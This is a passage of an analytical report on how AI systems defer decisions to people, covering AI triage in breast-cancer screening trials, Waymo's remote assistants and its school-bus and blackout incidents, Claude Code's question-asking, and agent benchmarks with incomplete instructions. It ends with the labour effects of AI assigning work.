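This figure also rises when the AI helps to find a harmless cancer. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The rest of the additional cancers might have appeared at the next screening, or never. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the optimistic view, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help settle this.

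MASAI is the strongest evidence that AI can improve screening, but it did not test inversion. It compared two readers with a package of one reader for most scans, two for the riskiest and AI marks for all of them. The results suggest that a second reader adds little on low-scoring scans, but they don't show how much the remaining reader adds. If the AI gave an obvious cancer a low score, that reader could still catch it, and the catch would count as a success for the AI strategy. Gommers told ecancer, in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The trial's radiologists were also moderately to highly experienced, and a less experienced one might do worse as the only reader.

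Keeping one reader also limits the saving. Even if every scan went to a single radiologist, readings could fall by only half.

### Spain: no reader for low-risk scans

AITIC came closer to inversion. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues screened 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024 with an AI called Transpara, which also scores scans from 1 to 10. According to CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, the plan was for people to read only scans scoring above 7. Two radiologists read those scans with the AI's help, and the AI strategy counted the others as normal.

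Every scan also went through ordinary double reading (ScreenPoint Medical, *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, 2026), so no woman's result depended on the AI alone. This protected the women and let the researchers see which cancers the AI would have cleared, but it also meant that AITIC only simulated inversion.

The AI strategy needed 64% fewer readings and found one more cancer per 1,000 women, but it also led to seven more recalls per 1,000. Clearing scans reduced recalls in PRAIM's calculation, but in AITIC the AI's help with the remaining scans seems to have added more recalls than clearing removed. The extra cancers and recalls came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. With tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional version, detection and recalls hardly changed, and workload fell by about as much.

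ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and ordinary reading missed 54. That difference of 43 doesn't quite fit the detection rates, which imply that the AI strategy found about 30 more cancers. The count of 11 may leave out some cancers that radiologists missed while reading with the AI. For ten of the 11, only one of the two ordinary readers had spotted the cancer, which suggests that those ten were hard to see.

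*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* allows a rough check on a cut-off of 7. It reports the scores that an AI with a similar scale gave to 949 cancers found at screening and 305 interval cancers. About two thirds of all scans in the sample scored 7 or less, including 26 of the cancers found at screening (2.7%) and 109 of the interval cancers (36%). So radiologists had also missed most of the cancers that the AI would have cleared. Clearing those missed cancers would not have changed the outcome of that screening, but it would have ruled out any chance of a more careful reader finding them.

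British researchers have been more cautious. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) assessed 17 ways to use AI with 10,889 women in Scotland. The researchers took the preferences of women and screen readers into account and kept at least one human reader in every version. In one simulated version, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a scan was normal. This saved 37% of readings and found every cancer that ordinary double reading had found. Much of the saving from AI is therefore available without inversion, so the case for removing the last reader depends on the additional saving.

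### Why accuracy is a poor guide when cancer is rare

*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* found that between 0.64% and 1.22% of women in screening studies had cancer. At rates this low, overall accuracy is almost useless for judging a deferral system.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women, eight have cancer. Two radiologists would find six of the cancers and recall 30 healthy women. If an AI cleared 600 of the scans, the radiologists would read only the other 400. In PRAIM, radiologists recalled about 1.2% of the women whose scans the AI labelled normal, so clearing 600 scans should avoid about seven unnecessary recalls. Depending on its accuracy, the AI might clear none of the six cancers that the radiologists would have found, or it might clear two.

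| | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists read everything | 6 | 30 | 968 |
| Careful AI clears 600 scans | 6 | 23 | 975 |
| Careless AI clears 600 scans | 4 | 23 | 973 |
| Every scan declared normal | 0 | 0 | 992 |

The careless AI misses a third of the cancers that radiologists find, yet it makes the programme more accurate. Declaring every woman healthy would be even more accurate. The accuracy identity has the same weakness, because it gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed cancer. In CoDoC's rule, maximising accuracy would mean setting λ to the share of women with cancer, here 0.008, but a screening programme will want a much higher value.

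Because cancer is rare, the AI's confidence also has to be read differently. The average woman in this example has a 99.2% chance of being healthy before anyone looks at her scan, so if a calibrated AI is 99% confident that her scan is normal, her risk is above average. A threshold of 80%, which suited the insurance claims, would clear almost everybody. Leibig and colleagues instead set the lower threshold to keep a required share of cancers above it, 97% in their main version. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* lists a simulation whose designers started from the workload and chose a cut-off that would exclude about half of all scans.

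In PRAIM, radiologists recalled 67 women who did not have cancer for each cancer they found among the scans the AI had tagged as normal. At the average of 39 seconds per reading, two readers would have spent about 126 hours for each cancer found. Among the untagged scans, the figures were about five unnecessary recalls and less than three hours of reading per cancer. These are rough estimates, since the researchers measured reading times only in the AI group.

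Whether 126 hours is too long to spend finding one cancer depends on what the radiologists would otherwise do with the time. If they read difficult scans more carefully, or screened women who would otherwise wait, they might find more cancers than the AI missed. If the programme employed fewer radiologists instead, it would save money but miss that cancer.

Checking a random sample of the cases the AI keeps is also less useful when errors are rare. A 5% sample of PRAIM's tagged scans would contain about 13,100 scans, in which radiologists could expect to find two cancers. To measure the AI's misses, a programme has to wait to see which of the women the AI cleared later develop cancer.

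The threshold may stop working as intended if the AI's scores shift. In de Vries and colleagues' study, the AI flagged 14.6% of scans, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, possibly because of new software in the X-ray machines. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's AI also needed a new threshold when it was run at 12 British sites. Higher scores mostly create extra work, which people notice, but lower scores would lead an AI that clears scans to clear more of them without anyone looking. Programmes can at least track the share of scans cleared each week without waiting for cancers to appear.

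### What radiologists would be left with

If PRAIM's AI had cleared the tagged scans, the number of cancers per 1,000 scans that radiologists read would have risen from six to 14. In AITIC, it would have been about 20. Radiologists would still find no cancer in the great majority of scans, but they would see it two or three times as often.

That could help, since people searching for something very rare may stop expecting to find it, but it could also make them recall too many women. The experiments on deferred galaxy images showed that an unusual mix of cases can lower people's accuracy, but the participants were not radiologists and the mix was far more lopsided. The mix depends on which scans the AI keeps. Leibig and colleagues' AI also handled the most suspicious scans, and they report that cancer was about as common in the deferred scans as in the whole population.

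The work would also become more demanding. In PRAIM, radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal, 30 seconds on an unclassified one and 99 seconds on one with a warning. Judging by the average times, clearing 57% of scans would save only a little over 40% of the reading time, because the normal scans are quick to read. A radiologist who filled that time with more deferred scans would have fewer easy ones between them.

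None of the three studies can settle the question. In PRAIM and MASAI, radiologists still read the normal scans, and in AITIC ordinary double reading continued alongside the AI strategy. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations assume a change in workload doesn't affect how well people read. Clinicians treating respiratory failure missed more treatments after a deferral message, so the assumption needs testing. A programme could start by removing cleared scans from some radiologists' lists while others still read everything, then compare the two groups on the same deferred scans.

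Training is a longer-term concern. Radiologists learn what healthy breasts look like by reading thousands of normal scans. If the AI clears most of these, new radiologists may need to practise on old scans, including some that the AI wrongly cleared.

### Who answers for a cancer that the AI cleared

When two radiologists read every scan, a missed cancer clearly calls their judgment into question. PRAIM and MASAI also held radiologists responsible, at least formally. In practice, a radiologist who spends 16 seconds on a scan the AI has tagged "normal" may be taking responsibility for a decision the AI largely made.

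Under inversion, no radiologist judges a scan that the AI clears. People made the relevant decisions earlier, when the manufacturer trained and tested the AI and the programme chose to use it with a particular threshold. Responsibility for the cleared scan would have to rest with the manufacturer, the programme, or both.

For now, a manufacturer can cite its product's approved use. ScreenPoint Medical states that Transpara is an aid for physicians reading scans, and that doctors should not base patient decisions solely on its analysis. Transpara's American clearance and European certificate don't cover use without a reader. A hospital that let it clear scans on its own would be ignoring these instructions, and would probably find it hard to blame the manufacturer for a missed cancer. Eisemann and colleagues want the risks and legal implications assessed, followed by guidelines that define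 when AI may replace double reading.

Choosing a threshold is like other decisions screening programmes already make. The UK invites women every three years, although more frequent screening would find some cancers earlier. Nobody holds an individual radiologist responsible for a cancer that grew in the third year. Health authorities could take responsibility for the AI's threshold in the same way if they openly accepted some rate of missed cancers in return for shorter waits or better reading elsewhere.

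This argument is weaker when the AI clears a cancer that any radiologist would have seen. AITIC suggests that such cases are uncommon, since both readers had spotted only one of the 11 missed cancers. The Norwegian data are less reassuring. Both radiologists had flagged 48 of the 69 cancers found at screening that the AI gave less than the top score. Many of those 48 scored 8 or 9, so a cut-off of 7 would not have cleared them, but they show that an AI can underrate a cancer that two people recognise.

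Elías-Cabot and colleagues say that clearing scans without a radiologist would require automated checks of image quality and "continuous postmarket surveillance of AI performance" (quoted in Radiology Business, *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*). A programme should also keep the AI's score for every cleared scan and have radiologists re-read the scan if the woman later develops cancer. Otherwise, neither she nor the programme could find out whether the cancer had been visible on the scan.

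Women would also need to know that a person might never look at their scans. In de Vries and colleagues' study, only 93 of the 17,421 women who came for screening opted out. But the others agreed to an AI that worked alongside two human readers, so their consent is weak evidence of how many would accept having no human reader.

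## Driverless cars and software agents that ask people for help

Driverless cars and software agents make a series of decisions in which each affects the next, and they have to choose when to stop and ask for help as well as what to ask. A mammogram doesn't change before a radiologist reads it, but a driverless taxi may block a road while it waits for an answer, and a software agent may make no progress while its programmer is at lunch.

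### How a Waymo car asks a question

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its cars can send questions to people it calls remote assistants. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and a letter the company sent to US Senator Edward Markey (2026) describe how this works:

1. The car's software meets an ambiguous situation, such as traffic cones in an unusual arrangement, and sends a question. It might ask which lane the cones are meant to close. It sometimes asks even when it could confidently go on.
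2. Waymo's system gives the question to a free assistant who has passed a test for that type of request.
3. The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
4. The assistant answers the question, marks a lane as closed, tells the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, proposes a path around the obstacle.
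5. The car compares the answer with what its sensors show and then follows it, delays it or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car holds back from a suggested path until a cyclist has passed.
6. The assistant returns to the pool to wait for a question from another car. If the first car still can't continue, roadside staff fetch it.

Assistants don't watch the cars between requests, so they can't step in unasked. They also can't steer, except with a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, which Waymo said nobody had used outside training. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for an answer, and Waymo says it resolves the vast majority of its questions before one arrives.

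This resembles inversion, except that the assistant's answer is only advice and the car makes the final decision.

### Staff, locations and response times

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 that some of the assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In its letter two weeks later, Waymo put the number of assistants on duty at any time at about 70, half in the United States and half in two Philippine cities. A separate team, based entirely in the US, deals with collisions and the police.

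Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 cars, about 43 for each assistant on duty. By August the fleet had grown to nearly 4,000, according to Small's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (2026).

A signal between car and assistant typically takes 150 milliseconds one way for the American centres and 250 for the Philippine ones. The full exchange, including the assistant's time to look and reply, takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

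*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats the slower overseas connection as a safety risk. It cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, but that research is about people who steer from a distance. An extra tenth of a second matters much less when the car is driving itself and the answer takes several seconds anyway. More importantly, the report found that all seven companies Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff help, and Waymo called the figure a trade secret.

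Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, disclosed more about its remote assistance in 2023. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time, and the company later said that a session typically occurred every four to five miles, as Gizmodo reported. Cruise employed one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

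| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars per assistant | 15 to 20 | About 43 |
| Miles between requests | 4 to 5 | Not disclosed |
| Share of driving time with assistance | 2–4% | Not disclosed |

The difference in staffing is probably smaller than it looks, because Waymo's 3,000 cars include some that are parked or charging. Miles driven give a better comparison. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, which is 340 miles for each hour an assistant is on duty. If they requested help as often as Cruise's cars did, each assistant would receive 68 to 85 requests an hour, or one every 42 to 53 seconds.

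That would be hectic but possible, since the cars resolve many requests themselves. Vogt said the same of Cruise's cars, which often asked for help before it was certain they needed it and then solved the problem before anyone looked (Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*). Waymo says in its letter that its cars now make far fewer requests per mile than before. The staffing figures are consistent with this, but they don't show how far the rate has fallen.

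### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required drivers to wait. The car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. These are preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles, presumably with people at the wheel, also passed the bus.

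The car might have stayed where it was without the assistant's answer. Under the accuracy identity, this looks like a deferral in which the person turned a right decision into a wrong one. Markey's office asked whether the assistant had lacked an American driving licence or had seen outdated images because of a slow connection. The assistant's location makes a missing licence unlikely, and outdated images less likely than for someone in Manila.

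The incident also shows a limit on the car's ability to reject advice. If a suggested path would hit a cyclist, the car can refuse it because its sensors detect the cyclist. But when the car asks for help because it can't tell whether the bus's signals are on, it can't check the answer in the same way. Its final say may therefore add little protection on the questions where it most needs help.

Waymo had already begun recalling 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, after earlier incidents in which its cars passed school buses.

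### When many cars asked at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But they sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. There were few problems for the first few hours. At around 5 pm, the cars' requests for help rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for them. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm.

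Most of the cars' decisions that day went well. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals, according to a company statement quoted in Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. But Waymo also recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that caused the blackout.

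Philip Koopman, a car-safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. That distinction is hard to maintain, because the cars created the queue by waiting for confirmation. Smith, a law professor, said another likely cause was a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can make delays spiral when there are more requests than the staff can handle.

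Waits can grow abruptly when demand rises. In a hypothetical team of 70 assistants who each need 30 seconds per request, the team can answer 140 requests a minute. At 120 a minute, the queue stays short and requests wait only seconds. If demand rises by a third, to 160, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes more than four minutes to reach an assistant.

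A blackout makes hundreds of cars uncertain about the same thing at once, whereas in the photograph experiment one difficult photograph didn't make the next any harder. A staffing ratio that works on average is therefore a poor predictor of how well the system copes with an emergency.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. Waymo lawyer Allison Drutchas said in Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) that the lesson was that in some places and at some times, a car should "trust its opinion and proceed" without waiting for a response.

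Other companies limit the damage in different ways. Zoox told Markey that it takes robotaxis out of service when its assistants are too busy. Aurora designs its driverless trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody replies. California now requires companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Its new rules also set training and licensing standards for remote assistants (Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). Answering calls faster would have helped the ambulance crew, but it doesn't reduce the queue of cars.

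### Adding the cost of asking to the rule

The accuracy identity gives the gain from deferring as d × (h − a), which counts only right and wrong answers and ignores delay. A car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes before correctly crossing the junction therefore scores the same as one that crosses at once.

To include the cost of asking, let *L* be the loss from a mistake, *w* the cost of waiting for an answer and *m* the cost of the person's time and attention, all in the same units. With *h* and *a* as before, and the costs averaged over the deferred cases, the net benefit becomes

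d × [(h − a) × L − w − m].

For a single decision, let *q* be the person's chance of being right and *c* the AI's. Asking is worthwhile if (q − c) × L is greater than w + m, which means that the AI should

ask if c < q − (w + m)/L.

This is the rule for learned deferral with a discount for the cost of asking. The discount shrinks as mistakes become more serious.

Suppose a software agent isn't sure which of two folders a programmer wants it to reorganise. The programmer would be right 98% of the time. Answering means five minutes of delay and five minutes of lost concentration, and a mistake would take an hour to undo. The agent should ask if its confidence is below

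0.98 − 10/60 ≈ 0.81.

If it were about to delete a folder that would take ten hours to rebuild, the threshold would rise to 0.98 − 10/600 ≈ 0.96. At 90% confidence, it should reorganise without asking but ask before deleting.

The blackout changed *w*. On an ordinary day, a confirmation takes a few seconds, so it makes sense for a car to ask even when it is fairly sure. When a reply takes several minutes and the car is standing in a junction, asking can do more harm than good. A fixed threshold can't account for this, but a system that tracks its queue could lower the threshold as the queue grows. It would still need a high threshold for dangerous manoeuvres, because a crash is just as harmful when the assistants are busy.

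Who bears the consequences also matters. Waymo pays the assistants and would take the blame for a crash, but the people stuck behind the car bear much of the inconvenience of waiting. A company that considered only its own interests would let its cars ask too often. A programmer who uses a software agent is the person most affected by its interruptions, delays and mistakes.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

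Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. A user describes a goal, and the agent reads files and writes and runs code until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. By default, it needs the user's approval for every action. This is human review rather than inversion, because the agent asks regardless of how confident it is. Users can switch to automatic approval, and the agent then decides when to involve them.

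Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code, its coding agent, between late 2025 and early 2026. New users approved all of the agent's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking each step and intervene when something goes wrong.

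In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks got harder. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. The most common reasons for each kind of stop were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
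| To get test results or diagnostic information | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many of these stops have little to do with confidence in the usual sense. Even a very capable agent can't continue without a password it needs, and the choice between two sound approaches may depend on the user's preferences. In such cases the user is almost certainly the better judge.

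The 32% of interruptions that supplied context or corrections are more worrying, because in at least some of them the agent had presumably carried on when a question would have saved work. Anthropic didn't measure how many of the agent's questions were useful, and it acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude also sorted the reasons itself, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying conversations. The data show that the agent asks more when the work is harder, as it would under a sensible rule, but they don't show that it asks about the right things.

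### Tests with incomplete instructions

Benchmarks can measure this better because their designers know what information is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version gave full instructions. In each of the others, the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6-sol, with four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for 20,160 runs in total.

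The effect depended on what was unclear:

| What was unclear | Main effect compared with full instructions |
|---|---|
| The goal | Completion fell by 57.2 points |
| The context, such as which data source to use | Agents used about 66,600 more tokens (units of text) per run |
| The constraints, such as which files were off limits | Completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance fell by 73.0 |

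Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask about its goal counted as not having finished. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run in which the agent asked something:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F.

Here *C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if not, *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if not, and *F* is the success rate of the same model and harness on the same task with full instructions. If an agent asked a question and failed, but succeeded in two out of three runs with full instructions, the failed run counts as 0.67. Runs without a question keep their original result. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the agent gets all the missing information whenever it asks.

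Even so, the agents' questions would have helped mainly with unfinished work and would not have prevented most of the constraint violations. An agent can usually tell when it doesn't know what to produce, but it may notice nothing wrong when the instructions fail to mention that certain files are off limits. It then makes a confident mistake, which a confidence threshold can't catch. The 73-point drop is partly due to the study's design, since the researchers marked agents against rules the agents had sometimes never been given. But people also forget to state rules they take for granted, so users would do well to spell out the limits at the start instead of relying on the agent to ask.

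How often an agent asked for help depended more on the harness, the software around the model, than on the model itself. A company that changes the harness may therefore change how often its agent asks, and should test this again.

*CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to judge when a question is worth asking. On IN3, a collection of vague and clear instructions, the trained agent asked a question for 85.6% of the vague ones and wrongly went ahead on the other 14.4%. Its decisions to ask or not were right for 83.95% of all instructions. Because that figure averages its accuracy on vague and clear instructions, its accuracy on the clear ones must have been below 83.95%, which means it asked needlessly on more than 16% of them. CLEAT performed best of the methods compared.

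Other benchmarks have started to penalise agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask when they should. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes one of these, HiL-Bench. *LHAW* (2026) flags an agent that repeats a question, asks for something the instructions already contain, or asks at least three questions for little improvement.

Needless questions and missed questions are rarely equally harmful, though an overall accuracy figure counts them equally. A needless question may waste a minute, while a missed one may waste a day's work or do no harm at all. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For the rest, a user could often let the agent go ahead and correct it afterwards. A benchmark would better measure whether an agent asks well if it weighted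 each missed question by the damage it caused.

### Authority over the machine

A remote assistant and a Claude Code user both answer questions from a machine, but they have very different powers. The user chooses the goal, can change it partway through, can refuse permission for an action and can stop the agent at any time, so the agent's questions add to the control the user already has.

Waymo's assistants have none of these powers. The passenger sets the destination, and the car decides when to ask for help and what to ask. It may ignore the reply. An assistant who notices something dangerous in the next street can't warn a car unless it asks for help. Waymo measures assistants' correctness and handling time, and immediately suspends the certification of any who make a mistake.

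Because the assistants cannot drive the cars, someone at the scene may also have to step in. During a shooting in early 2026, a police officer had to get into a Waymo car and drive it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, can drive a car at up to 10 mph, Markey's office found. Remote driving might have moved the Waymo car sooner, but it makes a slow connection much more dangerous.

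Some experts doubt that Waymo's cars are as independent as the company claims. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the remote assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", even though they don't fully operate the car. Smith classifies the car by what it does while it waits for help. If it keeps moving safely or gets out of the way, it meets the industry's definition of level 4, a car that needs no human driver in its area of operation. If it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith would arguably put it a level lower.

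Smith's test is more useful than asking who has formal control. In Austin, the car moved just after the assistant answered "No", although the software could have rejected that answer. In San Francisco, some cars stood still until somebody replied, although the software was in control. In both cities, the assistant had more influence over what happened than the word "advice" suggests, but could use it only when the car asked.

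## Who is in charge when the machine assigns the work

Waymo's remote assistants can't choose which cars to help, and an insurance handler under inversion wouldn't be able to choose which claims to judge. Fügener and colleagues anticipated this in their 2019 paper, writing that inversion causes a "hierarchical shift" in which "the AI tells humans what to do, and when". They wrote that this may be undesirable in some applications, even though inversion was the most accurate set-up they tested.

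### Boss or assistant

Fügener and colleagues described this shift in two ways. In the gloomier one, the AI is the boss. A company that knew only that the AI was more accurate on average would give it all the labelling and dismiss the people. Inversion saves some of their jobs because the team beats the AI alone, but they have to work below it. The researchers asked whether people would then be "buying themselves employment by moving down the hierarchy".

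On the optimistic reading, the AI is an assistant that removes the boring part of the job. People would spend less time on obvious photographs and more on difficult ones, and could use any time left over to learn skills that are hard to automate.

Fügener and colleagues made an exception for critical medical decisions, which they thought needed a responsible human for cultural and ethical reasons. In *How Can Humans Work With Artificial Intelligence?*, a summary of the paper on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they extended the exception to "perhaps legal decisions". They also called inversion-like arrangements "a looming threat" and asked whether people want to live in a society where computers are responsible for decisions and people help only with the uncertain ones.

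The same software could be more like Ana's boss or more like her assistant, depending partly on things the deferral rule doesn't specify, such as how long she gets for each claim and who judges her work.

### Four powers

A manager may set the goal, decide who handles which case, make the final decision and evaluate the staff. These powers don't have to go together:

| | Sets the goal | Chooses what reaches the person | Has the final say on it | Evaluates the person |
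|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims under inversion | Insurer | AI | Handler | Insurer |
| Waymo's remote assistance | Waymo and the passenger | Car | Car | Waymo |
| Claude Code with automatic approval | User | Agent | User | Nobody |

Inversion by itself gives the AI only one power over the handler, which is to choose her cases. The AI also decides the claims it keeps, but that gives it no authority over how she decides hers. Even when it chooses her cases, it applies a threshold that the insurer set and can change.

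An AI that assigns work may also come to evaluate people. An employer could use the accuracy estimates behind learned deferral to set pay or choose whom to dismiss. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 people did repeated tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or both. The AI gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but this did not reduce workers' motivation or their sense of fairness.

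The researchers found that workers reacted less emotionally to the AI's evaluations than to a person's. They warn of "silent exploitation", because workers' reactions normally limit how far a human manager can go. A lack of complaints therefore doesn't prove that an AI's evaluations are fair.

### The AI as principal and the worker as agent

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. The principal may not know whether the agent is capable of the task (hidden information) or is acting in the principal's interest (hidden action). In *Task delegation from AI to humans*, Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023) applied principal-agent theory to an AI that delegates to people. They reviewed 19 papers and interviewed 13 experts.

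They found that information is hidden from both the AI and the worker. The AI may lack data on a worker's strengths and workload, as well as facts that nobody has digitised. The worker usually can't see why the AI deferred a case, so it is hard to tell when the AI's instructions are mistaken.

As for hidden action, several experts thought that people who feared losing their jobs might give the AI false data to make it perform worse. One added that people worry less about ignoring a task when an AI assigns it than when a human boss does. Under learned deferral, if Ana dislikes flood claims, she could also be tempted to get some wrong on purpose until the AI stops sending them to her.

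The theory doesn't fit perfectly, because the AI has no stake in the outcome. If Ana gets flood claims wrong on purpose, the insurer loses money. Her conflict is with her employer, over what work she does and whether she keeps her job, and a more persuasive AI wouldn't resolve it. Guggenberger and colleagues note that a person still sets the overall goal.

Some of the suggested remedies are troubling. A few experts said that an employer might not tell workers that their instructions came from an AI, and one thought that people sometimes need to feel in control even when they aren't. Hiding the AI's role might reduce resistance, but it would deceive workers about who assigns their work and make the assignments harder to challenge. The experts were founders, managers, data scientists and academics, so the study isn't evidence of what people who receive work from an AI would think.

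### Whether inversion is more accurate

Fügener and colleagues argue for inversion on the grounds that it is more accurate, keeps people employed and gives them better work.

Inversion sometimes improves accuracy. It raised accuracy by ten points on photographs and 1.6 on fact-checking, but by almost nothing across the datasets that Xu and colleagues tested. The gain also depends on how much information the software has about the people it assigns work to.

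Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied what happens when software replaces a manager who knows the staff. Once Peru's environmental enforcement agency charges a company, it has nine months to complete the case, or up to a year with an extension. The researchers randomly assigned analysts to receive cases from managers or an algorithm, and followed 1,405 cases handled by 95 analysts.

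Analysts finished about 40% of their cases on time when managers assigned them, and about five percentage points fewer when the algorithm did. Fines and appeals showed no difference that would suggest the slower work was better. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, but the algorithm didn't match cases to experience. It can't have had much information about 34 of the analysts on its list, because the agency ran it before hiring them.

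The algorithm divided cases among people, not between people and an AI, and it also evened out workloads, so this wasn't a test of inversion. But it shows how valuable a manager's informal knowledge can be. Software that suggested completion dates without changing the assignments raised timely completion by about four points, mainly on cases that managers had assigned.

Workers don't necessarily object to an algorithm assigning their work. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* describes an experiment in an Alibaba warehouse, where either a machine or a person gave workers lists of products to collect. The same rule produced both sets of lists. Workers thought the machine was fairer, and those who got their lists from it collected products 16–18% more efficiently. This is compatible with the result from Peru, where the algorithm changed which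 cases people received.

Other evidence on acceptance is mixed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with online workers that found no significant differences in motivation or perceived fairness between AI and human managers. It also cites five studies in which people under algorithmic management felt they had lower status and had more negative emotions.

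### Whether it keeps people employed

Inversion keeps more people employed than full automation would, because somebody has to handle the deferred cases. But it usually needs fewer people than a workplace without AI. In the photograph experiment, each person would have labelled about 30 images instead of 100.

Call centres have moved in this direction by giving AI the simpler enquiries. Communications of the ACM reports that AI is reducing call-centre staff, although the extent is disputed. In Carrier Management (2025), Gadi Shamia of Replicant, which sells such AI, described a future with "fewer, better trained and better paid human agents" who handle only the most complex tasks.

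Employers may also cut more jobs than the AI has made unnecessary. ICMI, a training and consulting company for call centres, gives the hypothetical example of a team that takes 100,000 calls a month, averaging six minutes each, until an AI takes over 60% of them. If those were all routine three-minute calls, the average length of the remaining 40,000 is

(100,000 × 6 − 60,000 × 3) / 40,000 = 10.5 minutes.

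The AI has removed 60% of the calls but only 30% of the work. If an employer cut 60% of the staff, each remaining person would have 75% more work than before.

The remaining jobs may not be secure either. The AI will defer fewer cases if it gets better at the ones it now passes to people, and it may get better by training on the workers' answers.

### Whether the work is better

Fügener and colleagues based their optimism about job quality on Daniel Pink's *Drive*, a popular book about motivation, rather than on their own experiments. Hemmer and colleagues' participants did report more satisfaction with the images the AI passed to them, but those images were easier than average.

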